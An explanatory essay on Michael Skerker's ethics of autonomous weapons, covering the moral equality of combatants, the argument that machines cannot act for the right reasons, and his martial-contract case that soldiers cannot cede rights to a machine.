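# Michael Skerker on autonomous weapons and acting for the right reasons

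## Who is Michael Skerker, and what has he written about machines in war?

Michael Skerker is an ethicist at the US Naval Academy who writes about what soldiers, police officers and spies may do to other people. His main contribution to the debate about artificial intelligence in war is a 2020 paper written with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. It concerns autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. The Phalanx gun on US and British warships comes close to this when its crew leaves it in automatic mode, but the philosophers mostly have in mind more capable machines that would pick out and kill people. The three argue that soldiers cannot grant a machine permission to kill them, so an officer who sends one against soldiers wrongs them.

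Skerker did not co-write an earlier paper that readers easily confuse with this one. In 2015 Purves, Jenkins and Bradley J. Strawser argued that autonomous weapons are objectionable because a machine cannot act for the right reasons, that is, it cannot do the right thing because of the considerations that make it right. Five years later Skerker and colleagues credited that argument to "two of the authors", found a weakness in it and tried to give it a new basis.

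### From moral disagreement to the ethics of soldiering

Skerker received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 2004. According to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, his dissertation asked how people with different moral systems can settle a dispute over a practice that is good in one side's moral vocabulary and bad in the other's. He argued against starting from an account of what all people or all moralities have in common, although ethicists have often looked for a neutral norm above both systems. His later work relies more on common ground, since much of it is based on a duty that he thinks every person owes to every other.

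His first book, *An Ethics of Interrogation* (2010), is about the questioning of suspects and prisoners in general, while most earlier writing was about torture. His second, *The Moral Status of Combatants* (2020), defends the view that soldiers on both sides of a war may fight on equal terms. According to the publisher's page for the second book, the views are his own and not necessarily the Navy's.

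According to his US Naval Academy faculty page, *Michael B. Skerker, Ph.D*, Skerker has also advised and written ethics training materials for Naval Special Warfare, US law enforcement and the High Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a US government interrogation body. In *Interrogation and Torture*, a podcast for the Academy's ethics centre, Skerker (2020) discussed how a junior officer should expect to encounter these issues. This background matters for the paper on AWS because its argument relies on how soldiers understand their profession. One of its three authors, presumably Skerker, reports from a career spent with the US military that service personnel overwhelmingly accept the moral equality of conventional adversaries.

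### Two soldiers at a river

Just war theory separates the question of when a state may go to war from the question of how anyone may fight in it. The rules for conduct within a war are called *jus in bello*. Distinction requires soldiers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality allows an attack that will foreseeably kill bystanders only if the military gain outweighs the harm to them, and necessity rules out violence that serves no military purpose.

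Suppose one state invades its neighbour to seize an oilfield. Two corporals, one from each army, meet at a river crossing. Both wear uniforms and have taken care to avoid the nearby village, and they fire at each other.

According to the view called the moral equality of combatants, neither corporal wrongs the other by fighting. The invading state's leaders did wrong by starting the war, but both corporals may fight on the same terms. Barry and Christie explain in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that defenders of this view separate the question of whether going to war was just from the question of who may kill once it has begun. Michael Walzer gave the position its best-known modern statement. Jeff McMahan is its most influential critic, and the school that followed him is known as revisionist just war theory. Revisionists hold that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no moral permission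 to kill those who justly resist them. A bank robber does not gain the right to shoot a guard because the guard has drawn a gun on him, and revisionists think the invading corporal is in much the same position. Some also suggest that civilians who back an unjust war might be legitimate targets, or that soldiers who fought lawfully in one might in principle face prosecution.

Barry and Christie defend one of the positions in between, on which soldiers on opposite sides are sometimes equals and sometimes not. Reichberg (2013), in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, argues that the classical theorists of just war never expressly developed the idea of equality, although it is usually called "the traditional view".

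Skerker defends the moral equality of combatants. In *The Moral Status of Combatants*, he argues that revisionists wrongly treat a war as a collection of separate acts of violence, each needing its own justification, when collective military action is morally different in kind. He bases his alternative on a universal duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. The 2020 paper on autonomous weapons adds the practical consideration that no international body with the power to enforce its rulings can say definitively which side of a war is just, so a rule that let only the just side fight would leave soldiers with no authority to consult. In a later article, Skerker argues more generally that people must be able to follow professional norms based on what they know at the time, so an instruction to do only what *really* serves national security would guide nobody.

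This does not obviously defeat the revisionist, who could accept all of it as a reason for *laws* that treat both corporals alike and still hold that the invading corporal does a moral wrong each time he fires. Skerker answers that equality is part of the morality of war itself, and not just a convenient legal arrangement. The dispute is largely about whether the need for rules that soldiers can follow may affect what they are morally permitted to do, or only what a court should punish. This matters for machines because Skerker's case against AWS starts from the permission he thinks each corporal has against the other.

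### Objections that better technology would remove

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds to the common complaint that autonomous weapons would break the rule of distinction by making mistakes, such as firing on a farmer because the software took his shovel for a rifle. It argues that critics misread the legal rule and overlook how militaries are developing and deploying these weapons. The rule forbids combatants to "make civilians the object of attack" or to attack indiscriminately. It concerns what an attacker aims at and by what means, and soldiers who respect it still sometimes kill the wrong person. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but a commander who knew that his weapon confused farmers with riflemen half the time could hardly claim to be attacking with discrimination.

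Skerker and colleagues don't enter this debate. They take seriously the difficulty of telling targets apart, but they think militaries might avoid it fairly soon by restricting where the weapons operate, and that sufficiently advanced AI might one day overcome it. They also set aside worries that AWS could be hacked, that armed groups would get cheap models, or that leaders would go to war more readily if they could send machines. All of these problems depend on how good the technology is or how people use it.

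They are interested in the deontological objection. The word comes from the Greek for duty, and a deontological moral theory sometimes forbids the act with the best results. Many people think, for example, that a sheriff may not frame an innocent man even to prevent a deadly riot. They use this idea to test arguments about weapons, by supposing that an army using AWS achieves its just cause while keeping deaths to a minimum among civilians, its own troops and enemy soldiers. An objection is deontological if it still counts against using the machines in this case, and otherwise it is about results.

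The authors admit that they draw the line in an unusual place. Under their test, sparing civilians is a goal that an army can achieve to a greater or lesser degree. Other philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, treat it as a limit on how an army may pursue its goals, which would make the duty to spare civilians itself deontological. The difference matters little here, because an AWS that never hit a civilian would satisfy distinction on either reading, and we could still ask whether something was wrong with it.

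An objection of this kind has the advantage that better engineering can't answer it, but it is much harder to state. A submarine crew that launches a missile kills people it will never see, and most just war theorists accept such missiles. Anyone who finds killing by robot grotesque in principle has to point to something wrong with it that is not equally wrong with the missile. The 2015 and 2020 papers are both attempts to do that.

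### Influence operations, cyber attacks and automated surveillance

AI is only a side topic in the rest of Skerker's work on digital conflict. His PhilPeople publication list, whose newest dated entries are from 2023, includes only one item on AI weapons, his paper with Purves and Jenkins.

One of those 2023 entries concerns military attempts to change what people believe or do. Skerker (2023), in *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, offers a checklist simple enough, he hopes, for junior personnel:

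1. Is the message deceptive, or likely to stir up emotions such as hatred and fear?
2. Is the audience liable to deception, in the sense that deceiving it would not wrong it?
3. Is the purpose just?
4. Are the side effects in proportion to that purpose?

If the answer to the first question is yes, senior officers should scrutinize the deceptive operation. If the answer to any of the others is no, the operation is presumptively immoral, though Skerker allows rare exceptions for audiences that are not liable. Operation Mincemeat passes the test. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as a Royal Marine and planted false invasion plans on it for German intelligence to find. The victims were professional deceivers who, in Skerker's view, had waived their right to honest dealing by entering a contest in which both sides lie. One operation that fails is the East German secret police's 1968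 campaign to persuade the West German public that their government was secretly developing weapons of mass destruction.

Skerker does not discuss AI as such in the article. His examples include automated accounts, such as the Russian bots that posted as British users before the 2016 Brexit referendum, but he condemns these campaigns for their lies and their aims, and the automation does not affect his verdict.

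Skerker's work on cyber warfare connects to AI mostly through his editing. Skerker and Whetham (2021) edited *Cyber Warfare Ethics*, a handbook for military and security professionals that closes with chapters on AI and autonomous machines by Andrew Tidmarsh, Scott Robbins and Elke Schwarz. Skerker's own chapter is about the rights of people whom cyber operations target. In a passage that Cronshaw quotes in *Book Review*, he holds that whether an act violates someone's rights doesn't depend on the method used. If bombing a hospital or reading someone's diary violates a person's rights, then so does doing the same sort of thing through a computer network, whether or not anyone can trace it.

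*Moral Concerns with Cyberespionage* (Skerker, 2016), which is about eavesdropping, is the chapter that comes closest to the later argument about weapons. It appeared in *Binary Bullets*, a collection that Strawser co-edited, and responds to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British intelligence agencies. The chapter considers two practices. In keyword searches, computers collect communications across a region and flag those containing suspicious words. In metadata analysis, they map who contacts whom, and when, without reading the messages.

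He judges both by what he calls the security standard. The theorist first lists the tactics a state could use to protect people from rights violations, then keeps those that are most reliable, effective, efficient and proportionate, and finally picks from these the one that respects rights best. A gentle tactic that does not work is therefore ruled out before the comparison on rights. The standard rests on hypothetical consent, meaning what any person who wanted her own freedom protected would have to accept. Someone who accepts her own country's spies' methods abroad must also accept foreign spies using the best methods they have, even if those are cruder. Skerker's example is Uzbekistan, where, an aid worker told him, the security service recorded every visiting foreigner's calls on equipment that held thirty minutes and cut off any call that ran longer.

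Keyword searches do fairly well under this standard because Skerker likens them to a police officer walking a beat rather than to surveillance of a chosen person. He thinks privacy is infringed only when another person eventually learns a significant amount of information about an identifiable individual. A computer's scan does not meet these conditions, and an analyst reading an anonymous message usually does not either. A follow-up investigation of a named person does, but a just state facing serious threats can justify it if the earlier filtering is strict enough. Skerker is warier of metadata, which a government could use against its own citizens, and suggests that telephone companies hold the records until the state obtains a warrant.

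The argument here depends heavily on the requirement of a human reader. That requirement fits cases where an analyst reviews the results, but it fits less well where software acts on what it finds, say by blocking someone's travel before any person has looked at the file.

That requirement rests on a claim about machines that also appears in the paper on weapons. Skerker compares machines to falling boulders and wild animals, which can harm people but cannot infringe anyone's rights, because they cannot restrain themselves out of an understanding of what people owe one another. In 2016 this incapacity made automation seem fairly harmless, since a scan that nobody reads gives nobody power over the person scanned. By 2020 it was the main objection to autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible because a loss of privacy, as Skerker defines it, requires someone to learn the secret, while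 a bullet kills whether or not anything understands what it is doing. In both cases he places the wrong with the people who use the machine, such as the analyst who opens the file or the officer who launches the weapon.

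## Is it wrong to use weapons that cannot act for the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove, and preferably one that would not also condemn driverless cars. They offered two. First, they argue that no machine can make moral judgments, because nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules for it to follow. Their second objection is meant to apply even to a machine that judged every case correctly, because it still would not be acting for the right reasons.

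### Writing down what a decent soldier knows

Suppose a programmer tries to list everything a decent soldier knows about when to hold fire. She starts with a rule against shooting people who have surrendered, adds a clause about people who fake surrender, and then needs another for a man whose hands are up while his comrade keeps firing. John McDowell argued in 1979 that such a list could never be complete, because however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment works from general principles at all.

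Purves and colleagues also cite philosophers who do believe in principles. John Stuart Mill thought that every moral creed must leave some latitude to the person applying it. W. D. Ross thought that someone with two conflicting duties has to study the situation until she forms an opinion about which is weightier. Purves and colleagues argue that a computer has only its instructions. They leave open what else it would need, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together.

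The weak point here is the assumption about computers. The philosopher John Danaher replied within months on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. In *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), he argued that nobody has to write the principles out, because a machine-learning system could infer its own from large sets of sample cases. The authors had claimed to describe a limit that would "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality", and Danaher thought it unwise to make so strong a claim about what computers can never do.

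He was right about this. Today's language models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and no one gave them a code complete enough to settle each case. McDowell was talking about principles that a person could state and then apply. A trained network could be called a very long rule, since a computer executes it step by step, but it is not a code in McDowell's sense because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read.

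The quality of the resulting judgments is a separate question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats current models' failures as evidence against robust moral competence, and notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without a stable standpoint of its own. But these are faults in particular models, and the 2015 argument was meant not to rely on such faults.

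### Three kinds of mistake

A machine with no moral judgment might still kill fewer of the wrong people than soldiers do. The authors saw this, and they distinguish three ways in which a combatant can go wrong:

- An **empirical mistake** is a mistake about the facts, as when a soldier takes a camera for a gun, or a machine fails to notice that someone is trying to surrender.
- A **practical mistake** is a failure to carry out a sound decision. The soldier reacts a moment too late, or he is exhausted and hits a bystander.
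- A **genuine moral mistake** is one that a soldier could make with all the facts in front of him. He might judge, for instance, that destroying one mortar is worth the lives of the family in the house beside it.

The authors expect that AWS could make drastically fewer empirical and practical mistakes, since battles move quickly and machines can take in more information than people can. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and error-prone, and picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Sending the soldier instead would require a strong argument. The point about rules is not enough, because the 5% already includes any harm done by the machine's poor judgment. The authors need an objection to the other 95% of cases, in which the machine attacks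 someone a soldier would have been permitted to attack.

### The argument from right reasons

That objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states.
3. Machines do not have these mental states.
4. So a machine that decides to kill someone never does so for the right reasons, and there is always something wrong with giving it the decision.

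Philosophers disagree about which mental states premise 2 requires. On the belief-desire account, which the authors trace to Donald Davidson, a sentry fires for a reason if he wants to protect the camp, believes that firing will protect it, and fires because of both. On the other account, he has to *take something as a reason*. He must see the truck speeding towards the gate as counting in favour of firing. T. M. Scanlon describes this as a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason, while Mark Schroeder describes it as a kind of salience, in which the truck comes to mind when the sentry thinks about firing. The authors don't choose between the accounts, because they think a machine fails on either. Robert Sparrow, whose 2007 article "Killer Robots" shaped much of the debate, had been willing to credit robots with "beliefs" and "desires", at least in inverted commas, but the authors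 reject this.

Premise 1 is the argument's main moral claim. The just war tradition has long required a state to go to war with the right intention, and Christian writers since Augustine have also cared about the state of the individual soldier's will. The authors want a similar requirement to apply to each decision to kill. They borrow an everyday example to show how motives change an act. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous.

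They then apply the idea to war with two imaginary soldiers. The racist soldier longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is justly defending itself against an invader whose people mostly belong to that group, so he enlists and kills scores of enemy soldiers out of hatred, always within the rules of distinction and proportionality. The sociopathic soldier hates nobody and takes no pleasure in killing. He enlists, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he too keeps to the rules, but he never sees harm to someone as a reason against an act. They expect readers to be uneasy about sending either man to war, and an AWS looks a good deal like the sociopath.

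The authors answer the objection that a soldier's motives are his own affair, as long as he does the job properly, by pointing out that we care about a police officer's motives even when she is on duty. They also offer a variant called *Racist Policy*, in which the state makes it official policy to deploy racist soldiers, so the motive can't be dismissed as private. AWS would presumably also be deployed as a matter of policy. The authors use the same point about policy to address the fact that real armies already contain some sociopaths. A state that fails to screen out a few differs from one that decides to fight its wars with large numbers of them.

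The racist soldier is more disturbing than the sociopath, but he is less like a machine, because he disturbs us by having a motive that the machine lacks. So the argument depends mainly on the sociopath, and it's hard to know why he makes us uneasy. Anyone who imagines such a man will wonder what he would do if an officer gave him a bad order, or if nobody was watching. In the example he keeps to the rules, but readers may still expect trouble from him. In that case their unease is partly about unreliability, which better engineering could fix in a machine.

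### Landmines and driverless cars

The authors think there is a strong pro tanto reason against using AWS to make life-or-death decisions, one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. They explicitly reject an absolute prohibition as their conclusion, and say that using AWS could be right overall if the machines were significantly better than human soldiers. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) calls the argument unsound, but he presents its conclusion as being that deploying such weapons is impermissible, which is a stronger claim than the authors defend.

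Landmines show how the objection is meant to be weighed against other moral considerations. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, including children. A smarter mine might first check whether the person is a soldier. Purves and colleagues concede that their objection applies only to the smart mine, because it chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. They add that the smart mine would be a moral improvement in sparing civilians, and that this must also be weighed.

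This is candid but uncomfortable, because on the authors' view, making a mine more selective about whom it kills introduces a moral fault. The soldier killed by the smart mine would have been killed by the ordinary mine too, and it is hard to say what further complaint he has against the smart one.

Driverless cars raise the opposite difficulty. A car with failed brakes may have to swerve towards one pedestrian or another, and it too would do so without moral reasons. The authors reply that making lethal choices is part of a weapon's purpose but not of a car's, which is to move people around safely. They also expect such choices to be constant for weapons and rare for cars.

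Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks that neither reply succeeds. Against the reply about frequency, he argues that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so we should count only accidental civilian deaths, and that cars and weapons differ only slightly in this respect. This seems to beg the question, since the objection is about how a machine kills *legitimate* targets. His argument about purpose is better. A state fighting a just war uses its weapons to protect people and restore peace, so the mere fact that a machine is a weapon cannot count against it.

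The authors ultimately do not insist on the distinction. They write that any AI that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard, which perhaps no autonomous system could meet.

### If machines have no bad motives either

Two of the three authors later argued, in the 2020 paper with Skerker, that the objection has a more serious problem because it "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so it will never kill out of hatred or for revenge. If most human soldiers act from evil motives in war, anyone who cares about motives should welcome the machines.

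How much this weakens the argument depends on what premise 1 requires. Suppose that in some army seventy soldiers out of a hundred kill for the right reasons and thirty for bad ones. If the rule is that every killing must be done for the right reasons, the machine breaks it every time and the army breaks it less than a third of the time. If the rule only forbids killing for the *wrong* reasons, the machine never breaks it and the army still does. The 2015 paper uses the first rule, since it describes "a positive requirement to act for the right reasons".

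In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) takes the opposite view. He would rather deploy machines that cannot act for the wrong reasons than regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. He thinks only ideal troops would be preferable on grounds of motive, and that even this preference can be challenged because using machines could save human lives. To reach this conclusion about an army like the one above, he seems to need to assume that preventing a badly motivated killing matters more than securing a well-motivated one.

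But the positive rule is hard for human beings to follow. A soldier who fires because he is terrified, or because the man next to him is firing, isn't acting on the considerations that make the killing right, even though he isn't evil. If much of the shooting in war is like this, human armies also break the rule most of the time, so they differ less from machines in this respect.

Neither paper examines how common different motives are among soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a study of US troops in Iraq by the Army's Office of the Surgeon General, and calls the number of war crimes they admitted or had observed "staggering". This helps the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wants to compare robots with the average soldier rather than a perfect one. But the study is evidence about conduct, and we can learn little from it about why the soldiers who kept to the rules fired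 their weapons.

Dombrovszki suggests that, because of the chain of command, it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. However, an officer who sends an AWS into a valley does not know that a particular man is there, so she has reasons for sending the weapon but none for killing him. The authors could say that this distinguishes her from a soldier with a rifle. But a gunner who shells a trench without knowing who is in it also has no reason for killing any particular person there, and most people think the gunner can act for the right reasons.

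Skerker and colleagues propose repairing the argument by focusing on whether the agent doing the killing has the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, even if the agent doesn't use it at the time. A frightened private has this capacity, and a racist soldier probably does too, unless hatred has left him unable to see his enemies as people. Machines and sociopaths lack it. The argument therefore no longer depends on how many soldiers have bad motives.

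This keeps the conclusion but gives up much of the original case for it. The racist soldier and the Racist Policy were supposed to show that motives matter, but the new argument works even if they don't. It also isn't obvious why a dying man should care that whoever shot him *could* have acted for a good reason and didn't. The capacity to act for good reasons has to matter in some other way, and the 2020 paper ties it to the martial contract, under which soldiers permit attacks only by agents who can understand duties.

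### Could a machine act for a reason?

The repair makes premises 2 and 3 more important, since the argument now depends on whether machines have the capacity. In support, Skerker and colleagues say that beliefs and desires probably require phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be the one who has them. In 2020 they thought building such a mind was decades away, if possible at all.

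Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that consciousness is necessary for moral agency. She imagines engineers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no experiences. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything. Wanting a marker so that you can write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either, and a popular account of desire defines it by how it works with belief to produce action. Semler concludes that if the robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps, it has acted for a moral reason. This seems to follow on the belief-desire account, so anyone who wants to keep premise 3 has to explain why the robot's beliefs and desires are not real ones.

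Semler breaks responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. For example, a man might have to choose between a quick route home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would hurt nobody. He has to recognize that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick route, and be able to choose differently if the facts change. Feelings often help people do these things, but Semler argues that none of the three requires them. She also replies to the 2015 paper that if the problem is that nobody can codify morality, then it is a problem with how engineers program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

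Semler's argument is weaker on moral understanding. She points out that people can understand wrongs they have never suffered. People who have never been refugees, for example, can see why it matters that others are. But everyone in her examples has felt some pain or fear and may be building on that, as the philosopher Carissa Véliz has argued. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks the burden of proof now lies with those who say consciousness is required.

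All this seemed remote in 2015, when Purves and colleagues had in mind narrow machines whose targeting decisions might baffle even their creators. Those machines could not play chess, diagnose an illness or pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. General models can now converse fluently, reason through unfamiliar problems and explain at length why it is wrong to shoot a soldier who has surrendered.

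Philosophers disagree about what acting for a reason requires. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes an accommodating camp, which thinks a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent, from sceptics, who think current systems act only in accordance with reasons and never *for* them. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes the accommodating side, arguing that current language models already respond to reasons to some degree, because no exact algorithm could handle a demanding conversation without tracking what the user wants. It suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could also respond to its own.

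Keshet (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that a language model maps inputs to probable outputs, and that drawing at random from those probabilities is not a choice. He also argues that the model does not take on its outputs as commitments.

Neither argument settles the matter. Keshet describes the mechanism correctly, but a neuroscientist could describe a soldier's brain without mentioning reasons either. His point about commitment is better. A person who says he will never shoot prisoners has committed himself, but it is much less clear that a model has done so by producing the same sentence, since it will also produce an argument for the opposite on request. The argument in *Against Coercion* is inconclusive because a swindler can track his victim's reasons very well without sharing any of them.

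Premise 3 now needs an argument. In 2015 it was enough to say that the machines obviously had no beliefs or desires, but it no longer is. The most natural argument appeals to consciousness, and Semler has given serious grounds for doubting that argument.

A model that can state the right reasons for sparing someone still might not be guided by them if it controlled a weapon. Researchers could test this by altering only the morally relevant fact and seeing whether the action changes, but passing would show only that the machine's behaviour conforms to moral reasons, which the 2015 authors were willing to grant. A weapon also need not contain a general model. Dombrovszki thinks armies have little use for one because they want machines that only carry out orders. Premise 3 is as plausible now as it was in 2015 for a drone that only compares camera images with a library of vehicles.

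If engineers built a weapon that acted for moral reasons, they would face a different problem. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that we will have serious difficulty programming machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious. Robots may lack capacities, such as empathy, that people rely on to make such decisions. A more robustly intelligent machine might have these capacities, but it might also have moral standing, and then we would be creating someone to do our bidding and, in a war, sending them to be shot at.

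The 2015 paper had already suggested that if a machine could be an excellent moral agent, we might have to hand over all our moral decisions to it. The paper also raises the question of whether we should pity such a machine, and mentions Multivac, a computer in an Isaac Asimov story that is so burdened with humanity's troubles that it arranges its own destruction.

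## Why does Skerker think a soldier is wronged by being killed by a machine?

Skerker and colleagues start from the person the machine kills, whereas Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had looked for a fault in how the machine decides. Shooting someone normally violates his rights, so if two enemy soldiers can shoot at each other without either being wronged, something has to explain why. Skerker and colleagues think each soldier has in effect given the other permission.

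Skerker and his co-authors want to state exactly why people recoil from killing by robot, not to convert revisionists. They expect anyone who accepts the moral equality of combatants to feel this aversion, whether or not the doctrine is correct. This aim is modest, but their conclusion that an officer who deploys autonomous weapons breaches a contract with the enemy seems to do more than explain the aversion.

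### From the police officer to the enemy soldier

The argument uses terms from the theory of rights. A claim-right puts other people under a duty. If you have a claim-right against imprisonment, others have a duty not to imprison you. A liberty-right is a permission, and someone who acts on one wrongs nobody. Ceding a claim-right means giving it up toward particular people, who then gain a liberty-right to do what would otherwise have wronged you.

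Skerker and colleagues' first example is the police. An officer in a just society can arrest, hold and question a man without violence, and as long as she respects due process she does not wrong him, presumably even if he turns out to be innocent. Skerker and colleagues explain this by saying that he, like everyone else, has ceded certain claim-rights to the police, though he never signed anything. All of us have a duty to help protect other people's rights, and some of these, such as the right to collective security, can only be enjoyed together and need institutions to protect them. So we owe just institutions our support, which means paying for them, following their rules, not subverting them, and giving up any claim-right that would stop officials from doing their jobs. If everyone insisted on an absolute right against arrest, the police could not protect anyone. The permission does not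 cover brutal, corrupt or incompetent policing.

This duty extends to foreign institutions. A tourist, for example, has no grounds for complaint when a foreign police officer, acting properly, gives her orders. Armies are institutions too, and their job is to protect the people of their own country. A soldier therefore has a duty even to the enemy's army, provided that it represents a basically just state. Such a state largely respects its inhabitants' basic rights and enforces the law fairly, but it need not be a democracy. The soldier meets this duty by ceding his claim-right against attack by that army's soldiers. They cede the same right to him, so he may shoot back. The authors call this exchange the martial contract.

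A state can do one bad thing and still deserve support. Taxpayers should not stop paying for schools because of one year's dubious curriculum, and citizens should not overthrow their government over one bad foreign policy decision. The authors can therefore treat soldiers on the unjust side of a war as agents of an institution that still deserves support.

The contract models what soldiers would have to accept, and nobody expressly agrees to it. It fits volunteers best, because they choose the role when they enlist. The authors say that applying it to conscripts takes a more complex argument, but they do not give one. Soldiers also gain from the arrangement. The rule of military necessity, for example, lets a soldier attack the people he must attack to take an objective, and it protects him from gratuitous violence when he is the target.

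In Skerker's view, a soldier gives up only his claim against direct attack by combatants who represent basically just states and follow military norms. If he waived his right to life altogether, anyone could kill him without wronging him, including a civilian with a grudge. An enemy soldier still wrongs him by killing him wantonly or in a way that causes needless suffering, and a militant who poses as a civilian has no permission to kill him at all.

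### What it takes to hold a permission

Someone with a permission may choose whether to use it. Skerker and colleagues therefore think it is a kind of category mistake to suppose that soldiers could cede rights to something that is not a duty-bearer. A duty-bearer is an agent that can understand moral duties and restrain itself because of them.

A duty-bearer must first have the capacity for moral responsibility, which has five parts. She can:

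1. act voluntarily and intentionally;
2. physically act or refrain from acting;
3. understand, at a basic level, how her actions affect people and things;
4. form an intention to do a specific thing and carry it out;
5. form her intentions in response to reasons that she recognizes, moral or otherwise.

Very young children and people under hypnosis typically lack some of these. But responsibility is not enough, and a duty-bearer must also be morally mature. She must:

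6. largely control her impulses;
7. have morally significant interests of her own;
8. appreciate the rights and duties that bear on her interests and other people's;
9. judge when her duties require her to hold back from pursuing her interests;
10. weigh whether to use a right she does have, when using it will affect others.

The authors illustrate the last two with a landlord. She understands that she may not build an extension on someone else's building, and she can endorse this rule because she expects other owners to respect her property. She may also decide not to evict a tenant who has fallen behind on the rent because of a serious illness, even though she has the right to.

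A person can avoid harming others without being morally mature. Someone in a coma, for example, violates nobody's rights. A little boy who doesn't hit his brother because he fears punishment is obedient, but Skerker and his coauthors would not call him mature until he refrained because he understood why hitting is wrong.

Given these conditions, nobody can cede a right to a toaster or a power lathe. If an AWS is a machine like these, no soldier has given it permission to kill him.

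The officer who launches an autonomous weapon has permission to kill enemy soldiers, but Skerker and colleagues argue that she cannot pass that permission on to the machine. Similarly, a client who lets her tax accountant see her private financial papers does not entitle him to send them to another firm, and an executive in the middle of a negotiation cannot hand his authority to his seven-year-old daughter. The daughter is the closer parallel. The other firm could have read the papers if the client had agreed, but the child could not hold the authority at all, and Skerker and colleagues think the same is true of the machine.

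Skerker and his two co-authors give two reasons for taking the argument further. First, comparing future weapons to toasters assumes without argument that the weapons will not become responsible agents. Second, a lack of permission does not explain the horror. A terrorist has no permission to kill a soldier either, yet the thought of a terrorist seems to arouse a different emotion from the thought of a robot hunting someone down. In a footnote, they say that one of them does not feel this difference.

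### A machine that behaves perfectly

Skerker and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that an AWS could pick out combatants, recognize signs of surrender, follow the laws of war and act just as a morally responsible agent would. They still think it would not be a duty-bearer, because it cannot appreciate what a human life is worth.

On their view, a person can understand the gravity of killing someone only if she understands how much his life matters *to him*, and she can understand this only by starting from how much her own life matters to her. Two kinds of experience make this possible. One is a sense of mortality. A child can know that everyone dies, but adults come to feel that they will die themselves, as their grandparents did and as an older schoolmate did in a car crash. The other is having projects and commitments. People choose some over others, work at them, suffer when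 they fail, and come to see them as part of who they are. An adult who reflects on these experiences realizes that a stranger's life is as full and as valuable as her own.

Skerker and his co-authors think an AWS could have no sense of its own history, even if it kept a complete log of everything it had done, and could not fear death or enjoy being alive. Programmers could give it moral rules, but it could not recognize that they differ in kind from rules for matching shirts and ties. In one respect it would be worse off than a sociopath, who values his own life but fails to extend that concern to others.

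This is the least argued step in the paper. The authors write that it "seems incredible" to them that an AWS could value its own existence, partly because they doubt that it could feel anything. They also assume that understanding what a life is worth requires feeling. Their contrast between the child who knows about death and the adult who feels it makes this plausible for human beings. A current language model can explain very well why death is bad for the person who dies, but on their view this would put it at best in the child's position. Someone who agrees with Semler that moral understanding doesn't require consciousness will want a further argument.

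### One corporal, three deaths

Consider again the corporal at the river crossing, and suppose that he dies there in one of three ways.

In the first, an enemy rifleman shoots the corporal from the far bank. The rifleman follows the rules of war and serves a basically just state, so the corporal has ceded to him the claim-right that would have forbidden the shot. The rifle has no part in this exchange because the rifleman does the targeting.

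In the second case, an officer on a submarine launches a missile at the corporal's position from hundreds of miles away. Skerker and colleagues admit that distance makes it easier for her to avoid thinking about what she is doing. But she makes the targeting decision herself and can grapple with it. She knows that enemies could attack her and her fellow citizens in the same way, and that the people she is attacking care about their lives as she cares about hers. The corporal's permission therefore covers her too.

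In the third case, an officer sends an AWS to the crossing. It identifies the corporal as a combatant, checks that he is not surrendering, and kills him with the same kind of bullet the rifleman used. His death may be no more painful than in the first case, and it may help the enemy's war effort just as much. The authors hold that this time his rights have been violated, because the machine that targeted him could not hold the permission he gave to enemy soldiers. If he had survived, he could rationally resent the officer who sent the machine, but not the rifleman in the first case.

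The authors deny that the officer in the third case holds the permission herself and is merely using an elaborate weapon. They argue that the machine's agency has an "intermediate status". The AWS does so much of the selecting that the officer cannot count as targeting the corporal, but it understands too little to receive his permission. They concede that a cruder weapon, one unable to follow the moral rules of war, might not count as an agent at all, so the officer would simply be killing with it. Their objection is therefore aimed at capable machines, and it depends on whether a machine's agency can have this intermediate status.

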